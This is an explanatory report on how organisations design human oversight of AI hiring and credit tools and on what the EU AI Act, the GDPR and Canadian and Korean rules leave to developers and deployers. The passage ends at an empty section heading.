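# How organisations design human oversight of AI, and how much the law leaves to developers and deployers

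## What human oversight of AI is and who takes part in it

Human oversight of AI means giving people the task and the means to watch an AI system while it works, to judge what it produces and to step in when something is wrong. Researchers studied similar arrangements for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, now requires human oversight for systems in fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices.

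One example is a recruitment tool described in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Applicants record video answers to interview questions, and one part of the software transcribes them. Another part, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score between 0 and 100 percent. Sorting by these scores produces a ranked list of applicants. A recruiter then decides whom to invite to an in-person interview, and she may ignore the scores. Poor audio leads to transcription errors, which are more frequent when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score of someone who answered well.

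The developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider", is the company that built the tool and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the employer that uses it under its own authority. The recruiter is an overseer if the employer has given her the job of questioning the tool as well as using it. There can be other overseers too. In the version that Gaube and colleagues describe, a technician monitors the tool's overall performance and a compliance officer examines reports of unfairness. The applicant had no say in these arrangements and may not know that the tool exists.

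In a California lawsuit, the parties dispute whether screening software or the employers using it rejected job applicants. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports that a plaintiff accuses software from Workday, a vendor of personnel systems, of shutting him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. More than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim in a case against the company. Workday answers that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that employers switch on and configure the features, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly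 500 that had not. These are arguments under US law, and the judge will not hear the motions until March 2027.

Both sides could be partly right about a tool of this kind. Suppose 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 30 files at the top of the tool's ranking. She formally rejects the other 370 applicants without looking at their files, so their rejection depends entirely on the ranking. The developer can still truthfully say that the decision was the employer's.

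### What counts as oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Gaube and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which oversight is deliberate, so somebody must have assigned and trained the overseer. In their account, oversight is often spread over several people, and it is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. An employer can therefore draw up an impressive procedure and still not have effective oversight.

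Human oversight requires more than a person's presence, though confusing the two is the most common mistake. A recruiter who must click "approve" before any rejection goes out is present in every decision, but she oversees none of them if she clicks without looking. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define precisely because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing when a seller offers it as reassurance without evidence that the human has any effect. They advise asking what the person can see, when she can intervene and whether her intervention changes anything.

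Technical monitoring is narrower than oversight. In the hiring example, a warning tool tracks transcription errors and audio quality, and a dashboard flags performance figures that fall outside their limits. Software can do this without a person. Oversight starts when someone reads the warning, understands what it means for the applicant and has the authority to act on it, for example by setting the score aside and assessing the interview themselves, or by stopping the scoring.

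Public regulation is less direct. A public authority sets or enforces duties for developers and deployers, and seldom looks at a single job application. The employer's compliance officer also works with rules, but she is part of the tool's oversight because she can have it stopped.

Human oversight also does not make up for a badly designed system. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm has a design fault, and an organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risk.

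### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group in 2019, lists three common phrases for the human role in AI oversight.

- A person **in the loop** takes part in every decision. The recruiter must confirm each rejection before it takes effect.
- A person **on the loop** watches a system that runs by itself, and can intervene. The tool sends out rejections unless the recruiter stops one.
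- People **in command** keep ultimate authority over the system even when it acts alone, as *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains the term. The head of personnel can withdraw the tool.

Baum and Laux argue that having a human "in the loop" differs in kind, not just in degree, from having one "on the loop", and their test is what happens if the person does nothing. A recruiter in the loop must approve each rejection before it goes out, whereas a recruiter on the loop must step in to stop it. An inattentive recruiter therefore causes delay in the first design and wrongful rejections in the second.

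They then place oversight itself "on the loop", because an overseer has to stand outside the process she is checking. Not everyone uses the terms this way, partly because of their history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the person gives feedback that a model learns from. Because the phrase covers all three roles, it is safer to describe what the person does.

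One person can hold both positions. The recruiter makes the hiring decision with the tool's help, and her employer may also expect her to notice when the tool goes wrong. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, because a person who runs a process becomes familiar with it but loses some of the distance needed to check it. Where nobody else can do the checking on the spot, they suggest an independent reviewer higher up in the organisation.

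Each position also has drawbacks, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Watching for exceptions is faster, but it relies on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing only overall performance works at any volume, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late.

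Oversight roles also differ in timing. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) separates first-degree oversight, in which a person can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree oversight, in which a person can only correct it afterwards, as in audits and appeals. The difference is large for a job applicant, because a successful appeal is worth much less once somebody else has the job.

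### Why people want a human there

Laux gives three broad reasons for oversight. People may catch errors and make a system safer, they may protect values such as dignity and accountability, and their involvement may lead the public to trust the technology. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles lawmakers might want a human to play, including slowing a process down, giving reasons for a decision, preserving jobs and providing somebody to hold liable. They complain that lawmakers rarely specify which role they want, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the human fulfilled it.

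The design of oversight depends on the reason for it. If the aim is fewer errors, the recruiter needs information the tool lacks, such as the original recording, and time to form her own view. Even then, improvement is not guaranteed. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

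Protecting applicants from discrimination requires comparing results across many applicants. A recruiter going through files one by one could treat each applicant carefully and never notice that the tool marks down non-native speakers as a group. A technician comparing scores across hundreds of applicants can see that, though she may never open a file. Oversight meant to protect dignity differs again, because an applicant may reasonably want a person to consider her case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Crootof and colleagues accept that a regulator might require a human even if this somewhat reduces performance.

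Accountability requires a named person, a record of what that person knew, and real power to decide. Without that power, the person is only there to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it, and the notice showing which station was steering was too small for them to catch. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. An employer could treat a recruiter similarly by holding her responsible for every bad rejection while giving her forty seconds to check each one.

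Public trust is a more problematic reason for human oversight than the others, because the appearance of oversight may be enough to produce it. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. If the human is ineffective, that trust is misplaced, and an employer that wanted only the trust would have little reason to pay for effective oversight.

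### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruiter might, for example, see a candidate's score of 38 percent, watch the interview with that number in mind and find the answers thin. She still makes the decision, but the EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organisations to presume that the system is deciding and to oversee it accordingly.

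Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, an undue distrust of a machine's output that leads people to prefer a human prediction even when the algorithm has proved more accurate. A recruiter with this habit would reject sound scores along with bad ones, and her own prejudices would have more influence on her decisions. Experiments have found both tendencies among experts as well as lay people.

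Oversight is difficult to tune because warning recruiters about the tool's mistakes may keep them from trusting it too much but lead them to trust it too little. Counting how often they overrule it doesn't show whether they trust it appropriately. If a recruiter overrules the tool in 2 percent of cases, she may not be paying attention, or the tool may be right 98 percent of the time. To know whether she overrules it in the right cases, the employer needs some independent way of judging applicants.

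### What the law asks for, and what it leaves open

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties, including human oversight, for high-risk AI systems. "High-risk" is a legal class that depends mainly on a system's intended use, not on a finding that a particular product is dangerous. A good tool for ranking job applicants is therefore generally subject to the same duties as a bad one.

A harmonised standard is meant to turn such duties into workable instructions. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Following it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't has to show compliance another way. In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on AI, including on measures and procedures for human oversight. The standard on oversight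 is still a draft.

Until it is finished, organisations rely mainly on the Act's general terms. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", through measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The developer may build those measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

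Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how an employer should organise oversight of hiring day to day. For example, it doesn't specify whether a recruiter should see an applicant's score before or after watching the interview, how many applicants she may handle in a day, or whether anyone must open the files of the lowest-ranked applicants. It also doesn't set the number of people who must check a hiring decision, though for remote biometric identification two people must, as a rule, separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

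Laux read the Commission's original proposal as demanding effective oversight with little guidance on how to achieve it. He expected developers and users to have "wide discretion", and technical standards to supply the missing practice later. So the organisations that must provide the oversight also design most of it, and it takes up their staff's time and slows their hiring. If they design it badly, the first person harmed is an applicant who is rejected because of a poor microphone and is unlikely to find out why.

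## Establish what the law already requires

An employer that wants to use the hiring tool in the EU should start with two articles of the AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 sets the employer's duties as deployer, including whom it appoints to oversee the system. Neither article applies to recruitment until 2 December 2027. But EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, and using a hiring tool can breach it today.

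The AI Act also covers developers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is for use in the EU, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Member states may keep or adopt rules that protect workers better, so an employer has to check national law as well.

### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

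Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The Act doesn't define "effectively". A developer meets this duty by supplying a system that people can oversee, with suitable screens and controls. The deployer determines whether anyone actually oversees it. The overseers must be "natural persons", so a second AI system that checks the first can help them but can't replace them.

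The phrase about the period of use leaves some doubt about when oversight must happen. A recruiter who can stop a rejection before it goes out is plainly overseeing the tool during use. A monthly audit of past rejections is harder to classify, because the tool is still in use but the audit comes too late to help the applicants in the sample. The duty aims at prevention, so second-degree oversight alone would probably be a weak way to meet it.

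Under the second paragraph, that aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Picking better staff is the employer's concern and not part of that aim. The duty covers the tool's intended purpose and any misuse the developer could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter treating the fit score as a pass mark when the developer meant it as one piece of information among several. Oversight matters particularly where risks remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

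Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Before the system goes on sale, the developer must identify which measures it will build in, where technically feasible, and which the deployer will implement. The paragraph contains no scale for judging what is commensurate. A developer could decide that a warning about poor audio is enough, or that someone must review every low score, and could defend either choice as commensurate.

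The fourth paragraph lists five things that the developer must enable overseers to do.

- (a) They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies. The recruiter would need to know that poor audio lowers scores, and to have some way of seeing when it has done so.
- (b) They must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a recruiter can know all about automation bias and still follow the score.
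- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 38 percent is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether it predicts success in the job or measures resemblance to the 1,000 earlier applicants.
- (d) They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. For a hiring tool, a safe state might mean that pending applications wait for a person instead of lapsing into rejections, but that is an interpretation.

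The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five, so a developer may argue that a simple tool needs only a simple version of each.

Article 14 sets a number only in its fifth paragraph, which requires two people to confirm a match made by a remote biometric identification system. Such a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The two people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest. Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the paragraph without adding duties, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Judging whether a second reviewer catches much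 that the first one missed requires evidence on how people check each other.

### Article 26: people who oversee it

Article 14 alone would allow a tool designed for oversight to run with nobody watching it. Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. A recruiter who knows the tool well but needs her manager's permission to depart from its ranking lacks authority. If she has the authority but must clear 200 files by Friday, she lacks support.

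Article 26(2) doesn't specify how much is "necessary". The sensible reading is enough to do the things listed in Article 14(4) and to carry out the measures the developer has specified, which the deployer is largely free to organise in its own way. On that reading, an employer can't satisfy Article 26(2) by appointing whoever is available. But the paragraph doesn't require the employer to show that the appointed person catches errors, and the word "effectively" appears only in Article 14, which covers design. A court could still read the two articles together and require results from the deployer as well, so for now an employer has to allow for both readings.

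Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, following the developer's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. An employer should therefore decide in advance who can switch off the hiring tool during a recruitment round. If a technician finds that the tool marks down non-native speakers and then waits three weeks for a committee to decide what to do, the employer risks breaching these duties.

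Deployers must report serious incidents immediately, first to the developer and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act defines serious incidents to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory scoring may qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

Other duties in Article 26 affect what overseers have to work with. The deployer must make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data. An employer that chooses the video platform and tells applicants what equipment to use has some control over audio quality. The deployer must also tell applicants that a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This notice removes some of the secrecy around such tools, but it doesn't tell an applicant that her microphone lowered her score.

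The Act makes an exception for banks by treating their monitoring duty as fulfilled if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This exception does not cover the duty to appoint competent overseers.

### Supporting duties and fines

Three further articles bind the developer and determine how much an overseer can do. Article 9 requires the developer to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and control those it can't remove, partly by informing deployers and, where appropriate, training them. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 13 requires instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. If the developer of the hiring tool knows that transcription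 is worse for people who speak English as a second language, the recruiter should be able to learn this from the instructions.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for an applicant who learns of a problem after eight. The logs also record what the system did, and may not show why a recruiter agreed with it.

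National authorities will be able to fine both developers and deployers. Developers can be fined for breaching Article 16, among other duties. Article 16(a), as quoted from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes them responsible for meeting requirements that include Article 14. Deployers can be fined for breaching Article 26. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so an employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies, and since the 2026 amendment slightly larger "small mid-caps", face the lower of the two figures, so a developer with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000.

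Authorities setting a fine consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, whether the company was negligent and what measures it had taken. But to fine an employer for weak oversight, an authority would first have to show that the recruiter lacked the "necessary" training or support, which the law does not quantify. A fine also does not compensate the rejected applicant, who would have to claim under other law.

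### What is fixed and what is open

The table shows what the Act specifies and which choices it leaves to others. The last column lists who is likely to make each choice first, since authorities and courts may later disagree.

| Matter | Fixed | Open | Who chooses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of overseers | At least one person; two to confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | Any higher number | Deployer, within the developer's measures |
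| Qualifications | "Necessary" competence and training | Degrees, experience, hours of training, any exam | Deployer |
| Authority | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system | Whether she must give reasons or ask a manager | Developer for the controls, deployer for the permission |
| Timing | Oversight during the period of use | Before or after each decision; all cases or a sample | Both |
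| Review time | Nothing beyond "necessary support" | Minutes per case, cases per day | Deployer |
| Automation bias | People can remain aware of it | Whether they see the score first, and whether awareness changes what they do | Both |
| Detection rate | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risk | What share of errors overseers must catch, and how anyone tests this | Nobody has to set one |
| Suspension | Duty to suspend when there is reason to suspect a risk | How much evidence counts as a reason | Deployer |
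| Records | Logs for at least six months | Whether to record the overseer's own reasoning | Both |

The missing detection rate is the most serious gap, because an employer can fill in every other row and still have a recruiter who misses nine out of ten wrong scores. Some vagueness is defensible, since a rate that suits a hiring tool would be absurd for a surgical robot, and a fixed number of minutes per file would soon be out of date. These are good reasons not to set one number for all systems, but less persuasive reasons to let an organisation set no number at all.

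Commission guidelines and the harmonised standard on oversight may narrow the gaps. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and the standard is not yet finished.

### When the duties start

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses such as recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a few days beforehand. The official text on EUR-Lex now gives two dates:

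- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include CV-sorting and credit scoring;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), lawmakers explained the delay by saying that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time.

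Parts of the Act already apply. The bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces among them. The Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment, so if the hiring tool read applicants' emotions from their faces, it would be unlawful no matter how well someone oversaw it. Rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and most transparency duties followed in August 2026.

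Developers and deployers of all AI systems also already have a duty on AI literacy. The amendment weakened this duty, so they must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) will be stricter for high-risk systems, because it will require the people overseeing them to have the necessary competence.

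Some systems will remain exempt for longer, perhaps permanently. If a developer puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in a recital that selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the developer first sells the hiring tool in October 2027 and never significantly changes its design, a private employer could buy it in 2030 and neither company would have the duties described above. The employer would be exempt because the exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. Developers therefore have a reason to sell early and avoid significant design changes, which would leave applicants without the protection. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even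 if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For some other regulated products, the Commission may limit requirements such as Article 14 where a product law already protects people equally well. A manufacturer of medical devices should check for such a decision, due by August 2027, before settling its oversight design.

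### Decisions by machine alone: Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the AI Act's risk classes. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. A rejected job application can easily qualify. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

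Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't forbid a tool from rejecting job applicants automatically while a recruiter stands by to stop it, but Article 22 of the GDPR may forbid this, because a recruiter who never looks at a case has taken no part in deciding it. A token review wouldn't solve this. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

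In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that supply scores. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the score, but SCHUFA declined to reveal the weights in its formula, arguing that its customers made the decisions.

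The Court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

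The ruling weakens the argument that a decision isn't automated because a person takes the final step. In the example of 400 applications, the recruiter formally rejects 370 people whose files she never opened, and it is hard to argue that she did more than draw strongly on the ranking. SCHUFA scored people on its own account, whereas a hiring vendor often handles applicants' data on the employer's behalf, in which case the employer would probably be responsible for the automated decision. The Court didn't say how strongly a decision must draw on a score. A score that settles 95 percent of cases is close to the facts the Court considered, but whether 60 percent is enough is open to argument.

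Article 22 may yet change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it in a separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". A draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that negotiations were still to come. Article 22 had therefore not changed by then, and an employer should follow the existing text.

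### Canada and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making specifies when a person must make the decision herself, which Article 14 leaves open. The directive binds federal departments, which must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system. The score on this questionnaire places the system in one of four levels. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, people must be involved at defined points and a person must make the final decision.

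An official can therefore look up whether she has to make the final decision, which a recruiter in the EU can't do. The weakness is that the department answers the questionnaire about its own system. A score above 50 percent leads to level III, but enough credit for safeguards takes 15 percent off the raw score, which can bring a borderline system back to level II. The level also doesn't determine how long the official spends on a file. The Directive is the government's instruction to its own departments, so it doesn't cover someone applying to a private company.

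South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers private business. It requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring and loan screening, but like the EU Act it leaves the detail to later rules and guidance. The duty falls on companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. An employer that only uses a hiring tool it has bought appears to count as a "user", so it would have no duty to appoint a competent overseer like the one in Article 26(2) of the EU Act.

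The Korean penalties are also much smaller. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and a company can be fined for poor supervision only if it has ignored an order to fix the problem. The government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

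## See how the developer's choices set the deployer's duties

By the time an employer buys the hiring tool, the developer has settled much of what the employer must do. It has decided whether the tool counts as high-risk, what the tool is for, when it gives a warning, what the recruiter sees on screen and what she must do under the instructions. Article 26(1) of the AI Act then requires the employer to use the tool as instructed. Two employers with equally good recruiters can therefore have different duties because they bought from different developers.

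### Whether the tool counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but Article 6(3) lets a developer exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
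- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a person's finished assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Profiling means using someone's personal data to evaluate them automatically, for instance by predicting their performance at work, so a fit score clearly counts.

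The developer makes this assessment itself, and must document its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database. If the exemption holds, the high-risk duties no longer apply to the developer or the deployer, so the employer does not have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26(2). An applicant can lose that protection through the developer's assessment, and will probably never see the document that explains it.

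Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the hiring tool would have almost no chance of an exemption. In one example, the Commission treats as high-risk a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them to decide who gets an interview. A developer couldn't change this by adding a recruiter who may overrule the score, because the classification depends on the tool's purpose. The developer also couldn't exempt the transcription software separately if transcription and scoring together influence the decision. Software that files CVs in a searchable database, schedules interviews or confirms a professional accreditation can qualify for an exemption.

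The guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts even when final. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a developer that misclassified it to avoid the duties, but only if they discover the misclassification. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. An employer could also ask to read the assessment, particularly if a supposedly exempt tool produces shortlists. The Act doesn't oblige the developer to show the assessment to anyone but the authorities, so the employer would have to make access a condition of purchase.

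### What the tool is for

A system's risk class depends on its "intended purpose", which the developer sets in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Sales material counts because a company could otherwise advertise a product that "finds your best candidates" and state in its terms of service that nobody may use it for selection. The European Commission says such a disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the company's presentation promotes the high-risk use. Software sold for general use without consistent limits can also count as high-risk if a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable.

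For a tool that is plainly high-risk, the wording of the purpose still affects how the developer and the employer divide the work. If the developer writes that the fit score "helps recruiters decide which interviews to watch first", an employer that rejects everyone below 50 percent departs from the instructions. The developer must still plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which this surely is. If the purpose were instead "helps recruiters decide whom to reject", the developer would have to test and document the tool for rejection, and the employer could rely on that work.

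### Thresholds, screens and logs

A threshold is the value at which the tool does something, such as marking an applicant "not recommended" or warning that a recording is poor. This seemingly technical setting determines how much work the overseer has and how many errors she never hears about.

Suppose that 40 of 400 applicants' recordings are bad enough to distort the score. With a sensitive audio threshold, the tool flags 100 recordings, including 36 of the bad ones. With a less sensitive threshold, it flags 30, including 20 of the bad ones. If each check takes ten minutes, checking takes the employer almost 17 hours at the sensitive setting and misses four bad recordings. At the less sensitive setting, it takes five hours and misses 20. Article 9 requires the developer to test the system against thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't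 specify how many missed recordings are acceptable. An employer that can't change the setting has to accept the developer's decision on that.

The threshold a developer sets for fairness alerts may not match the law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a developer that expects every group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the tool proposes interviews for three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which is below the limit. With groups this small, selecting one more woman would raise the figure to 100 percent. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer isn't bound by the developer's measure and must consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. An alert can help her decide when to investigate, but a ratio of 85 percent could meet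 the developer's threshold and still be unlawful.

The developer also designs the screen. Wilson and colleagues sort features of human-machine work by whether they come from the system's design, such as how it presents its output, from the setting, or from both. In the hiring tool, the developer decides whether the recording is one click away from the score or in another program, and can make the recruiter enter her own rating before the score appears. An employer could tell recruiters to rate candidates first, but if the score is already on the screen, they would have to ignore something they have seen.

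Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names automation bias but not the opposite error of trusting the system too little, so a developer worried about compliance has a reason to encourage overseers to overrule the system too often. Those mistakes would harm the deployer, along with any applicant whom a recruiter wrongly marked down.

Logs determine what anyone can check later. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. The developer of a hiring tool must make it possible to record events relevant to risks and monitoring, but could reasonably claim to have done so without recording which recruiter opened which file. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the employer may also have to ask for the logs. The developer must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but either company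 may be able to delete the logs after six months. An authority investigating in the third year might therefore find documentation of exactly how oversight should have worked, but no logs showing whether it did.

### Built in or written down

Article 14(3) lets the developer choose which oversight measures to build in and which to pass to the deployer. Laux read the version in the original proposal as making the two share responsibility, and suggested giving developers further responsibilities case by case where gaps would otherwise appear.

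The deployer learns of its share from the instructions, so it is unclear what happens if a careless developer leaves the measures out. In Principle's legal analysis, *Human oversight of AI systems*, notes that the Act does not plainly oblige deployers to oversee high-risk systems. Read literally, Article 26(2) could mean only that if a deployer chooses to have overseers, they must be competent. In Principle takes the better view, that deployers must provide oversight. It argues that the literal reading would defeat the purpose of the rules, and that Article 27 requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight, which assumes that they have some.

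Article 9 limits the choice in Article 14(3). It puts design first, so a developer can't rely on instructions to handle a risk that it could feasibly have designed out. The developer must also consider what knowledge and experience to expect of deployers. For example, instructions that require a statistician would suit a bank better than a bakery hiring two assistants. The draft European standard on oversight would further limit what developers may leave to deployers.

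Within these rules, a developer could sell quite different products under the same description. The table shows two invented versions of the hiring tool, both with the same scoring software.

| Risk or task | Built-in version | Instructions version |
|---|---|---|
| Poor audio | The tool withholds the score and asks a person to assess the interview | The recruiter must listen to two minutes of every recording |
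| Influence of the score | The score appears after the recruiter has entered her own rating | The score is always visible; the instructions advise rating first |
| Low scores | No rejection goes out until someone has opened the file | The employer must "ensure appropriate review" |
| Unequal results | The tool compares groups after each round and alerts the compliance officer | The employer must compare groups itself |
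| Records | The log shows who opened each file and who overruled a score | The log shows the scores; the employer must record its own reviews |

Both versions appear lawful. The version that relies on instructions is easier to challenge, because software can measure audio quality and the developer would have to explain why a recruiter must judge it by ear. But "technically feasible" is an imprecise test, and developers of recruitment systems normally assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the division of work before the tool goes on sale.

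Suppose the licence fee for the version that relies on instructions is €10,000 a year lower. Listening to two minutes of each of 400 recordings takes a little over 13 hours. Over 20 recruitment rounds a year, that comes to about 267 hours, or €12,000 at €45 an hour, not counting the time needed to compare groups and keep records. The tool with the lower fee therefore costs the employer more overall if recruiters follow the instructions, and saves money only if they skip some of the checks. A purchasing department that compares only licence fees will miss the cost of this staff time.

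The employer has more control with the instructions version, because it can design its own checks and change them when they don't work. With the built-in version, it depends on the developer's judgement, and if the audio threshold is wrong, every customer misses the same kinds of applicants. Recruiters may also assume that a recording without a warning is fine. An employer would do best with built-in measures that it can inspect and tighten but can't quietly turn off.

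The developer's choice between building in a safeguard and leaving it to the instructions affects who is likely to be blamed for the same harm. Suppose poor audio garbles an applicant's answers, the scoring software, which is identical in both versions, gives her 38 percent, and the employer rejects her. If the built-in version should have withheld the score and didn't, the developer's design is the first place to look for fault. If the recruiter was using the instructions version and didn't listen to the recording as the manual required, the employer has breached Article 26(1), and the developer can cite the manual as evidence.

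### What the employer still decides

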